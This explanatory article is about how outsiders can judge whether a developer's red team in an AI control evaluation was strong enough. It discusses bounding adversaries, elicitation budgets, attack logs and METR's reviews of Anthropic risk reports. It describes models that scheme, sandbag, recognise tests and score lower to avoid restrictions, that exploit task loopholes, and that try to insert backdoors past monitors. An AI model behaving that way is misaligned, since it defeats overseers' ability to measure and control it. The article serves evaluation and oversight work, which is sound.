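# How outsiders can check the strength of a developer's red team in AI control evaluations

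## What a control evaluation claims and why it depends on the red team

A control evaluation tests whether a developer's safeguards around an AI model (monitoring, access limits and human review) would prevent serious harm if the model were trying to cause it. AI models now write code, run experiments and use software tools with little supervision, often inside the developer's own network, where a hostile model could plant a flaw in important software or sabotage safety research. Developers stage an attack because they cannot wait for a real one to find out whether their safeguards would hold.

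*How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, a summary from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a control evaluation as a game between two teams. A blue team sets up the safeguards. A red team plays the hostile model by getting the untrusted model, a capable model whose intentions the developer doesn't assume are good, to attempt the harm. A pass counts as evidence that "even adversarial models cannot cause unacceptable outcomes".

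In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer divides a control evaluation into four steps, using a coding deployment as the example. First, the developer picks a measure of risk, here the number of backdoors (hidden weaknesses that let an intruder in later) that the model gets into company code. Second, researchers build programming tasks that resemble the real work and in which the model could insert a backdoor. Third, the red team prompts the model to carry out promising attacks against the safeguards. Finally, the researchers use the results to estimate how many backdoors would get past the safeguards in real use.

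Outside reviewers usually receive the result of a control evaluation as a finished number. Outside review in this area is still new. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot exercise by the independent evaluation group METR, assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Why assume hostile intent

It would be simpler to show that the model means no harm. The trouble is that nobody yet knows how to show it. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, set out the problem as a product of three probabilities. Scheming is a model's hidden pursuit of goals that its developer would reject, and the chance that it ends in disaster is

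P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes).

A developer can try to reduce any of the three terms. Arguments about the middle term concern alignment, the match between a model's goals and the goals its developer intended. Balesni and colleagues judged the science behind these arguments "too nascent" to support a safety case. The first term was more promising in 2024, when a developer could still argue that a model lacked the situational awareness that scheming requires. That argument has since weakened. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described models that regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and experiments in which models score lower when told that a high score would bring restrictions. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good intent. In December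 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) still concluded that developers cannot guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

A control evaluation estimates the last term and sets the other two to one. If a scheming model would get past the safeguards no more than 5% of the time, the product is at most 5%. The method is attractive because this bound holds whatever the model's real intentions. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) explains that Google applies this reasoning to its internal agents, treating them as potential insider threats.

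A review of a million coding tasks offers only limited reassurance about present models. Shah and Flynn report that most of the events their monitor flagged in that review came from misunderstanding or overeagerness, with no hostile intent. But a competent schemer's actions would be over-represented among the events the monitor missed, so the finding is strong evidence about everyday accidents and rather weak evidence about competent scheming, which control evaluations exist to cover.

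Because a control evaluation doesn't assume that the model has good intentions, the developer has to rely on how well its red team can imitate a malicious model.

### The claim as an inequality

Call the full rule by which the simulated hostile model decides when and how to attack its attack policy. The word "policy" matters because timing is part of it: a model that waits for a careless reviewer on a Friday evening is following a different policy from one that tries its luck on every task. Let r(a) be the chance that attack policy a causes the specified harm unstopped, over whatever stretch of deployment the developer has specified. Let r(red) be the highest rate that the red team measured, and m any margin that the developer adds on top for error. The evaluation is conservative, meaning that it errs towards overstating the risk, only if

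r(red) + m ≥ the highest r(a) among all policies that the model could carry out.

The safeguards pass if r(red) + m is no higher than some acceptable limit. A pass supports the conclusion that the real risk is below the limit only if r(red) + m is also at least as high as the rate for the model's own best attack. Anyone can check the comparison with the limit from the developer's report. The comparison with the model's best attack is a claim about the quality of the red team, and the measured rate is not evidence for it.

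Suppose the red team's best attack has a 3% chance of causing a disaster in a deployment with a hostile model, and the safeguards pass because the acceptable limit is 5%. If the model's best policy could reach 20%, the developer has approved a deployment at four times the risk it was willing to accept. Adding a safety margin to the red team's result would not have solved the problem, since the safeguards could pass with a margin of at most two percentage points, and covering the gap would take seventeen. Over a hundred such deployments, the developer would expect about three disasters and get about twenty. This can happen without anyone cheating or miscounting, because the 3% accurately measures what a mediocre attack can achieve.

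The gap in this example is invented but plausible. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that the measured share of harmful attempts that one monitor missed ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, depending on how much work went into the attacks. They argue that any claim of conservativeness needs its own argument.

A weak red team can only make the safeguards look stronger than they are. If the red team had reached 8%, the safeguards would have failed, and that result would hold even if the team was unskilled, because its attack worked. A reviewer can therefore mostly trust a failing result and should focus on checking the passing ones.

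One exception is that a red team of gifted humans may find attacks the model could not carry out, which the inequality does not cover. Counting those attacks overstates the risk. This is safe but can be expensive, because the developer pays for safeguards against an opponent that does not exist yet. UK AISI uses this argument to support fitting safeguards to a model's known limits, since it considers near-term models unlikely to respond to safeguards in the best possible way. The argument is fair, but it also gives developers a plausible excuse to leave awkward attacks out of the count. Each exclusion is a claim that the model cannot do something, and a reviewer should want evidence for it, as for any other claim about ability.

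### The bounding adversary

The red team has to supply what Clymer calls a "bounding adversary", a substitute at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces. The developer cannot test against the real opponent, and results from testing against a substitute apply to the real opponent only if the substitute is no weaker.

Whether the red team is weaker depends on whom it stands in for, and Clymer separates two cases. Both involve elicitation, which means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. In human-bounding elicitation, the red team stands in for human attackers who might adapt or prompt a model for harmful ends. The red team's strength is fairly easy to check here, in principle, because a reviewer only has to compare the labour and skill of the two groups. As an example, Clymer compares a red team of a hundred full-time contractors with lone-wolf terrorists. The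 team is larger than the likely pool of attackers and probably more skilled, and if outside researchers publish better methods, the team can read the same papers. A reviewer could check most of this from staff records and timesheets.

Generalization-bounding elicitation is harder. It addresses the risk that the model will behave worse in deployment than in the test because something in the real setting brings out behaviour that the test did not. For instance, a model might hold back bad behaviour when the situation looks like a test. The red team has to build a version of the model that behaves as badly in the test as the real one might in deployment, and the team's size and qualifications are not enough to show whether it has succeeded.

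A control evaluation mostly needs this harder kind, since its attacker is the model. A developer that defends its red team by listing the members' credentials has therefore answered the easier question. Credentials still matter somewhat, because people usually devise the attacks that the model then carries out. But even there, human skill may be a poor guide to what a model would try. Clymer points to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human participants did. If a model's best way of working is unlike a person's, experienced people may not think of it.

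Any such bound applies only to a fixed deployment, with the same model in the same surroundings. Clymer advises running the evaluation again if either changes. The bound is also limited because the red team replaces only the models that the developer has classed as untrusted. *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats* proposes a usable test for the others, under which a model is trusted if its behaviour in the evaluation is representative of its behaviour in deployment in every respect that matters for safety. If a developer uses a second AI model as a monitor and classes it as trusted, the red team will not replace it. The reviewer should therefore know which models the developer classed as trusted and why.

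### Two ways the bound fails

If the deployment is fixed and the untrusted models are correctly identified, the red team's figure can be too low for two reasons: the red team may have missed the best attack, or the model it used may have performed below its full ability.

These are easy to confuse, but adding one number to the earlier example separates them. The model at full ability could reach 20%. In the condition in which the red team used it, the best possible attack would have reached 8%. The red team found an attack that reached 3%. Of the 17-point gap between 20% and 3%, 5 points come from an incomplete search and 12 from a model working below its full ability.

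| | Rate of unstopped harm |
|---|---|
| Best attack, model at full ability | 20% |
| Best attack, model as the red team used it | 8% |
| Attack the red team found | 3% |

The developer's report shows only the bottom row. From that row alone, a reviewer can't tell whether the result reflects a poor search, a poorly performing model, or good safeguards.

The remedies differ as well. More attackers, more time and fresh ideas would close the gap between 3% and 8%, but not go beyond 8%. A second red team with the same underperforming model would reach the same limit, and the agreement between the two teams would look like confirmation. A developer could also bring the model to full strength and still miss the best attack because nobody thought to try it.

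The model may fall short deliberately, which is known as sandbagging, but it may also fall short without scheming. Clymer lists as possible causes an aversion to harmful tasks that persists despite the developer's attempts to remove it, and a habit of imitating what a human would say instead of working out the best way to do the job. Either would lower the red team's score.

### What access lets a reviewer do

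How much of this a reviewer can check depends on what the developer allows, and three kinds of access come up again and again.

With API-only access, a reviewer can send a model their own prompts and attacks and read its outputs, but isn't given its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) or allowed to train it.

Fine-tuning access also lets a reviewer train the model further on data they choose, usually while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The reviewer can then test whether a little training brings out abilities that prompting did not.

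On-site access means working on the developer's premises and equipment. It lets a reviewer examine the model's internal workings, safeguards and confidential records when the developer would not share them outside the building.

API-only access is the most common kind of access and the weakest for checking a red team. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that sampling outputs cannot cover the vast range of possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on the evaluator's own technique. A reviewer with only an API therefore has the same problem as the red team. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this worse. Because of it, Apollo Research argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) that tests for deception now require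 looking inside the model. Control evaluations also test a model together with its safeguards, which a reviewer cannot examine through an API to the model alone.

The names for these arrangements are not settled. Charnock and colleagues sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, and count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts custom fine-tuning in a separate class, "outside-the-box" access, along with logs, source code and internal documents. A reviewer who negotiates for "grey-box access" may therefore be allowed to see some internal numbers but not to train anything, so it is safer to name the specific right, such as fine-tuning on custom data.

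The same negotiation should cover how much time outside evaluators get. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had a week at most. They also report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to build new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

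## What to ask for: the record of the red team's work

Outside reviewers usually arrive after the red team has finished. A reviewer with a few weeks can't repeat months of attacks but can read the records of them, which the developer can share without giving anyone access to the model's weights.

What a red team finds depends heavily on how the developer runs it. Bengio and colleagues list as influences who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they make and what tools the model can use. They also warn that finding no flaws doesn't imply low risk, since teams that lack access or resources often miss them. Outsiders can ask for seven records that cover these influences and others that matter in a control evaluation.

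### The seven records

The reviewer should first ask for a staff record that gives each red team member's experience and time on the project, notes anyone who also helped to build the safeguards, and names the AI tools that did part of the work. A control red team needs both security specialists and people who can get good work out of a language model, because without the second group the team will tend to leave the model below its full ability. Even if the team is described as "experts", the reviewer still has to ask what they had to work with, since access varies with the kind of team. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of the practice, found that crowdworkers had fixed time limits and only API access, while experts sometimes received versions of the model without its guardrails.

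The effort record covers working hours, computing power and money. Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) and found engagements that lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Computing power can matter as much as staff time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. The reviewer should therefore ask for the team's best result at each stage, as well as the total effort. If the best attack's success rate rose from 1% to 3% in the final week, more effort would probably have raised it further.

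The record should also show what the red team knew about the safeguards. A scheming model might learn about them from documents, code or long experience with them, so the red team should have known at least as much as the model could find out. If the team knew less, the measured rate may not be conservative.

The same file should contain the team's instructions, word for word. Without them, a reviewer can't tell whether the team didn't try an attack because nobody thought of it or because the developer never asked for it. The wording can also matter. Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and gave each version to the same attacking model, which used the same search method throughout. Across 22,500 attacks on five target models, the success rate varied with the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm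 and less often when they defined harm explicitly. Moderately specific descriptions of the risk led to less success than very general or very precise ones. These attacks aimed to produce harmful text, so the directions of the effects may not carry over to control evaluations.

A fourth record describes whether the attackers had feedback, so that they could try something, see whether the safeguards caught it, and try again. A capable model might work out in advance what people discover only by trial and error, and a red team without feedback has to match that foresight. This is a reason to give the red team feedback even if, as a developer may object, a real hostile model would get few practice runs or none. The reviewer should want a good argument before accepting a rate from a team that had no feedback.

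The attack log should list every attack family (a group of attacks that rely on the same kind of weakness), including those that failed. For each family, it should give the number of attempts, the tools the model had, the best result, and why the team moved on. Suppose two developers both report that 3% of attacks got through, but one tried twelve families, eleven of which failed, and the other tried only one. The first developer has some evidence about eleven routes that the second never tested. The log should also name the ideas that the team considered but left out, with the evidence that the model couldn't have used them.

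Scoring deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because small choices can move a result across the acceptable limit. If 8 of 200 attempted attacks succeed, the success rate is 4%, which is under a limit of 5%. But if the model refused to attack in 60 of those attempts and another 20 failed because the test environment was broken, only 120 attempts tested the safeguards, and the rate is 6.7%. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples were spoiled by refusals and to treat broken tasks as a standard hazard. In an example it gives, METR first estimated that the model GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers threw out successes that came from exploiting loopholes. To check the scoring in a control evaluation, a reviewer needs the scoring rule, the name of the person or model that applied it, and a sample of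 raw transcripts to score again.

Finally, the reviewer should ask when the red team stopped and why. Teams stop because they run out of time, money or ideas, or because the result is good enough for the developer. Only running out of ideas after a long stretch without improvement is evidence that the search was thorough, and even then another team might have had other ideas. A stopping rule written before the first attack is much better evidence than an explanation given afterwards.

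### OpenAI's list for outside evaluations

OpenAI published its playbook in May 2026 for outside bodies that test its models and others. It recommends that evaluation standards require six disclosures:

- the claim that the evaluation tests
- the content of the tasks
- the system tested, including its tools and safeguards
- the budget in turns, tokens, retries, time and cost
- the methods of elicitation
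- the checks for problems such as sandbagging, refusals and loopholes

To test a claim that safeguards hold, OpenAI wants evaluators to draw out the "strongest credible attack" from the relevant adversary. They should then report which behaviour they were testing, how they configured the safeguards, how they elicited the attack, how much effort they allowed, and what harness they used (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and chances to retry). If the score is still climbing when the budget runs out, OpenAI wants the report to call it a lower bound. A control evaluation would then report the red team's 3% as "at least 3%", so that whoever approves the deployment knows the true figure may be higher.

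None of the six disclosures covers who the attackers were, what they knew about the safeguards or which attacks failed. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test whether a model is misaligned, but that matters little for a control evaluation. OpenAI makes the details subject to security and confidentiality concerns, and a developer could apply that exception to almost anything in an attack log. The reviewer should therefore ask to read the log in confidence and discuss publication separately.

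### What METR learned from Anthropic's documents

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports show how much an outsider can learn mainly by reading and asking questions. A developer uses such a report to argue that its models are unlikely to take harmful actions on their own that contribute to a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that risk to be very low but not fully negligible for the models then in use. The argument combines evidence about the model's goals, its abilities and the safeguards, so it is broader than a control evaluation.

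For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it, sample data from its alignment tests, and internal evidence about the model's autonomy. METR also sent a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm or deny. One was that METR had enough access to get the model to perform comparably to the best Anthropic had seen internally. Another was that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose at any point in training. Both would be good questions for a red team to answer in writing, since a wrong written answer is harder to excuse than an omission.

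Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers with employees who hadn't seen them, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. It couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

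In 2025, METR agreed with the report's overall conclusion but found two of its three main claims less well supported than the report suggested. It only "mostly" agreed that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It also thought Anthropic had overstated the results of its trials with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known fault. The auditors had caught faults that were broad, common and easy to trigger, so the trials gave little reason to expect success with subtle or rare ones. The same objection applies to a red team whose record contains only easy finds.

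METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from March 2026, followed three weeks of exchanges in which Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It marked as "uncertain" one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It accepted the claim that the model's abilities were limited but criticised the evidence, which was mainly a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. Five of them first said that the model was likely to be able to replace a junior researcher soon, or already could. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, so the final count was zero. METR suspected that the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

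The exchange most relevant to red teams was about a test of covert sabotage. The model had to complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention, and Anthropic treated its score as an approximate upper bound. METR expected that further training could raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. METR also recommended red-teaming Anthropic's monitoring and code review, and using fine-tuning for stronger elicitation.

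Both reviews disagreed with Anthropic about evaluation awareness. In 2025 METR argued that the model could learn to recognise a test without any visible reasoning about it, so reasoning transcripts that showed no sign of recognition couldn't rule it out. In 2026 METR expected the model to recognise artificial scenarios and found the results "not very informative" without a study of how often the model did so and how that changed its behaviour. Anthropic has since moved some way towards this view. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

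METR added that it was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of ability. This public use is reasonable evidence about ability, because many users were trying to get as much as they could out of the model. Like the review of a million coding tasks, it is weaker evidence about competent scheming, and it is no evidence about the red team. A reviewer who has to decide before release won't have this evidence.

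Reading documents can be enough to reject a developer's case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on a different part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion, partly because of how Anthropic had designed and interpreted a staff survey. Establishing from documents that a red team was strong is much harder. A log doesn't include attacks that nobody thought of, and the reviewer has to trust the developer that the log is complete. Neither of METR's sabotage reviews lists an attack log among the materials METR received.

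Reviews with similar titles can also differ in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic shared extensive non-public data a few weeks later for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anyone who relies on a review should check what material the reviewers saw. Earlier drafts are worth requesting too. METR published two versions of its Opus 4.6 review and recommends the earlier one, which covers Anthropic's report as METR first received it. The later version omits two significant issues and six minor ones that METR dropped after Anthropic revised the report.

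### Counts that an outsider can check

Much of METR's work was finding out what Anthropic was claiming and how firmly. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature until companies make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes a template of 22 fields that a developer would fill in for each category of harm before citing a red team's failure to find harm as evidence of safety. The developer names the harm and the threat, describes the attack procedure, and gives the exact numbers of independent trials and harmful outcomes, both in the same unit. It also reports an upper limit on the harm rate, the smallest effect it decided in advance to look for, and how attacks from held-out families performed. Other fields record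 how often the procedure finds harm in a system known to be unsafe and in an acceptable one.

A developer can most easily mislead itself when choosing what to count as a trial. A red team that reports "500 attacks" may have run 500 trials or only one. If an expert makes a hundred attempts and adapts each to the one before, Kaur counts one trial, because the attempts aren't independent. The whole effort from a fresh start is a campaign. A second trial requires a new campaign, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

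Current disclosures fall far short of this. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one measured harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents described how far the results depended on each other, which readers need to know to interpret the rate.

Even exact counts can mislead. Anthropic's document on Claude 2, an early model, reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But the model had answered each prompt five times, for a total of 1,640 responses. Anthropic didn't publish how many of those were harmful. The number could be anywhere from 4 to 20, so the rate per response could be as low as 0.2%. Anthropic published the less flattering rate, but a developer that reported the rate per response instead could make its safeguards look up to five times better.

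A reviewer could use both lists together, but would still have to add some questions.

| Record | OpenAI's six disclosures | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers and their skills | None | None |
| Effort | Tokens, retries, time, cost | Number of independent trials |
| Knowledge of the safeguards | None | None |
| Feedback between attempts | Number of turns and retries | Fixed set of prompts or adaptive campaign |
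| Attack families and failures | Methods behind the result | Performance of held-out families |
| Scoring | Validity checks and their effect on the score | Exact counts in one unit |
| Reason for stopping | None | Smallest effect to detect, set in advance |

The blank rows mostly concern people, perhaps because both lists came out of tests that rely mainly on a fixed set of tasks. The reviewer has to ask about those rows separately.

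### Warning signs

Some features of a record should make a reviewer doubt a passing result even before running any tests. Each can have an innocent explanation, which the developer should be able to document.

- The log contains no failed attempts. Attackers normally fail a lot, so either the team tried very little or the log is incomplete. The reviewer should ask for raw transcripts with dates.
- Every attack belongs to one family. The result then applies to that family, however many attempts the team made.
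- The developer gives a percentage without counts, or the denominator changes from one table to the next. Refusals and broken tasks may be hiding in the total.
- The attackers knew less about the safeguards than an ordinary employee could look up. A model that works inside the company might know more than they did.
- Corrections all favour the developer. In Anthropic's staff survey, the published account mentioned follow-up only with people whose first answers were worrying. A fair check would also have gone back to some of those who had given reassuring answers.
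- The safeguards changed after the last attack. Even an improvement can open a new gap, and the red team's figure belongs to the old version.
- Effort stopped at the first pass. If the team attacked, the developer repaired the safeguards, and the team stopped as soon as the rate fell below the limit, the final round may have been much shorter than the ones before it. The reviewer should compare the hours in each round and ask for another at least as long as the longest.

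## Was the model used at its full ability?

Records can show that a red team worked hard, but not that it used the model at its full ability. In the earlier example, 12 of the 17 missing points were lost because the model performed below its full ability. This can happen even when no one is hiding anything. The prompt may have been unclear, the model may have lacked a tool that it will have in deployment, or the run may have ended just before the attack would have worked.

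Nobody has settled how much elicitation is enough. Google DeepMind points out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. For tests of dangerous abilities, it uses the effort a motivated bad actor would make as the standard. A control evaluation has a firmer minimum because the attacker is the model in a specific deployment. The red team's model should have at least the tools, running time and number of cooperating copies that the deployed model will have.

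### What each method adds

The method that takes the fewest resources is to improve the prompt, for instance with clearer instructions or a few worked examples. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, automated this on hacking exercises by having the model revise the task prompt after each failure. This worked better than retrying with the same prompt and required only one extra call to the model per attempt.

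Tools that let the model run code or search the web help more with some tasks than others. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tried to bring out the most dangerous abilities of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Most of the improvement in biology came from web browsing and from training the model not to refuse. Neither helped much with hacking. The model had never refused the hacking exercises, it didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

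A team can also generate many attempts and keep the best, if it has a way to identify the best one. Wei and colleagues distinguish settings that an attacker can reset from settings that keep a record of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks after several failures. A deployed model will often face the second kind, since a single detected attempt could end its chances. Counting a success whenever any of ten attempts gets through would then overstate the risk. But a model might draft ten plans and act on only one, so the red team should allow for that.

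Some of the largest reported gains come from the agent scaffold, or the harness around the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 33% of a set of real software bugs with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) gives two more examples. Meta reported a 5% success rate on one class of memory errors, and Google's Project Zero team reached 100% with straightforward changes to the agent. On a set of hacking exercises, another team spent five weeks raising a published score of 40% to 92%, though better models may explain part of that rise.

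Several copies of a model can also work together, for example by criticising each other's plans. There is little evidence on how much this helps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* includes only a hypothesis that such teams beat a single agent on harder questions but not on the easiest ones. A reviewer should insist on such teams mainly where the deployment itself runs many copies.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. Wei and colleagues trained a model on just 33 of its own successful runs, and it then did better on separate test exercises. Longer training made its answers less varied, which lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. Fine-tuning may also add little. When OpenAI tried several further methods on its hacking model, none added more than four percentage points. OpenAI attributed this to the model's earlier training as an agent, which had already produced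 most of the improvement.

Wei and colleagues spent less than $36 on computing to raise the success rate on the hacking exercises by more than 40% in relative terms, from a baseline of 58%. The largest gains required an environment that the attacker could reset. Still, a red team can't cite cost as the reason it tried only one prompt and one scaffold.

### The Institute's protocol and its "five to twenty times"

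UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that its researchers use to make elicitation less haphazard. Before an experiment, they set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot. They check that test material hasn't leaked into training, look for gross failures, make sure the model has suitable tools, and work through prompting techniques that might help. Afterwards, they report what worked and what failed in a common format. UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, so a completed checklist shows that the researchers took care but doesn't prove that the model reached its limit.

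The same page states that elicitation can improve performance as much as "increasing training compute between five and twenty times". That figure goes back to December 2023, when Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques for improving finished models. They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

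compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the amount needed to reach the same score without the technique. If a model with a web browser matches a model without one that was trained with five times the computing power, the gain is 5.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language test, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
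| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Calculator, search and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | No change |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on one mathematics test | 200 times |
| Agent scaffold | Over 10 on one coding test | About 80 times |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They found that most techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 5 times would, and some as much as increasing it more than 20 times. Both numbers are lower bounds, so the survey doesn't support a range of "between five and twenty". The estimates are also three years old, and developers now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models, so a red team can't count on the same gains from adding them. The estimates are still a good reason to take elicitation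 seriously, but they can't be used as a safety margin because nobody knows how to convert training compute into a rate of successful attacks.

### Reading success against budget

The best recent measurements cover the effect of letting a model work longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens, far more than most tests allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points. On a set of software tasks that already had a generous budget, nearly doubling it added 0.3 percentage points.

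In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), each doubling of the token budget raised models' scores on hacking tasks by about the same number of points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

A reviewer should therefore ask for success rates at several budgets. Suppose that two red teams report these results:

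| Budget | 1× | 2× | 4× | 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 10% | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| Team B | 10% | 18% | 21% | 22% |

Team A gains 8 points with every doubling, so its results don't show where the rate would level off. Another doubling might raise it to 42%, so under OpenAI's rule the team should report "at least 34%". Team B's gains shrink from 8 points to 3 and then 1. If each gain is still about a third of the one before, Team B's rate will level off near 22.5%.

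McFadyen and colleagues use a stricter test. They take the gain from the last doubling and convert it into points per tenfold increase in budget:

remaining growth = (rate at full budget − rate at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30, the gain per tenfold increase in budget is about 27 points for Team A and 3.3 for Team B. They call it a plateau only when this figure is below 1 point, so even Team B hasn't reached one. To do so, its final doubling would have to add less than 0.3 points, and few red teams run enough trials to measure a gain that small. With 200 runs at each budget, each rate has a standard error of about three points, so Team B's last gain could easily be noise, and the true gain could also be much larger.

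Even a true plateau shows only the limit of the method used to run the model. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that letting a single attempt run far longer than usual added almost nothing. When they split the same total budget over ten separate attempts, the share of questions with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. Someone who saw only the single-attempt curve would have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

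It helps to know why the failed runs ended. If they ran out of tokens, the budget was too small. On three of the benchmarks, over 90% of failed runs ended because the model kept giving much the same answer. When that happens, a new prompt or a fresh start is more promising than a longer run.

Developers also need to set a new budget for each model. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens, the best models can reliably complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to 14 hours. Newer models gain more from a large budget, so a cap that was adequate for testing last year's model may lead developers to badly underestimate this year's.

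These curves may not apply to control evaluations. AISI found that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A model attacking safeguards may get no sign of whether a monitor has noticed the attack. The red team therefore has to measure the curve for its own attacks rather than reuse one from a coding test.

The developer may want to stop at the budget with the lowest cost per success, a measure that the security company Irregular proposed in its work with UK AISI. This makes sense for spending efficiently, but it stops too early for a conservative estimate, because the success rate can still be rising after the cost per success has started to increase.

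### When prompting is enough, and when training is

Most red teams prompt the model and don't train it. Joshua Clymer's argument tree, in the Redwood Research post that introduced the bounding adversary, sets out what a developer must then show. He assumes that the team uses a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions even when they are harmful. Prompting it is enough if three claims hold:

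1. The developer has listed the ways in which the model might plausibly underperform.
2. Helpful-only training removes most of them.
3. Any that remain are unlikely.

Harm aversion shows why the second claim is often reasonable. If developers include some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training, the aversion will probably show up there and the training will correct it. A reviewer can ask which dangerous tasks the developer included and how often the model still refused during the red team's attacks. Refusals are easy to count, but someone has to read the transcripts to find half-hearted attempts.

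The model's tendency to imitate human methods is a harder problem. In Clymer's example, a model has to fool a detector that reads its internal activity. No person has ever had to do that, so imitating human methods would work badly. Training on examples written by people might even strengthen the tendency to imitate them. The third claim mostly concerns a model that deliberately underperforms, and only on the few tasks that matter most.

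If the developer can't defend these claims, it can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, which has different requirements. The training tasks must bring out the same weakness as the test tasks. The training must also score weak performance lower than strong performance, and this penalty must actually remove the weakness.

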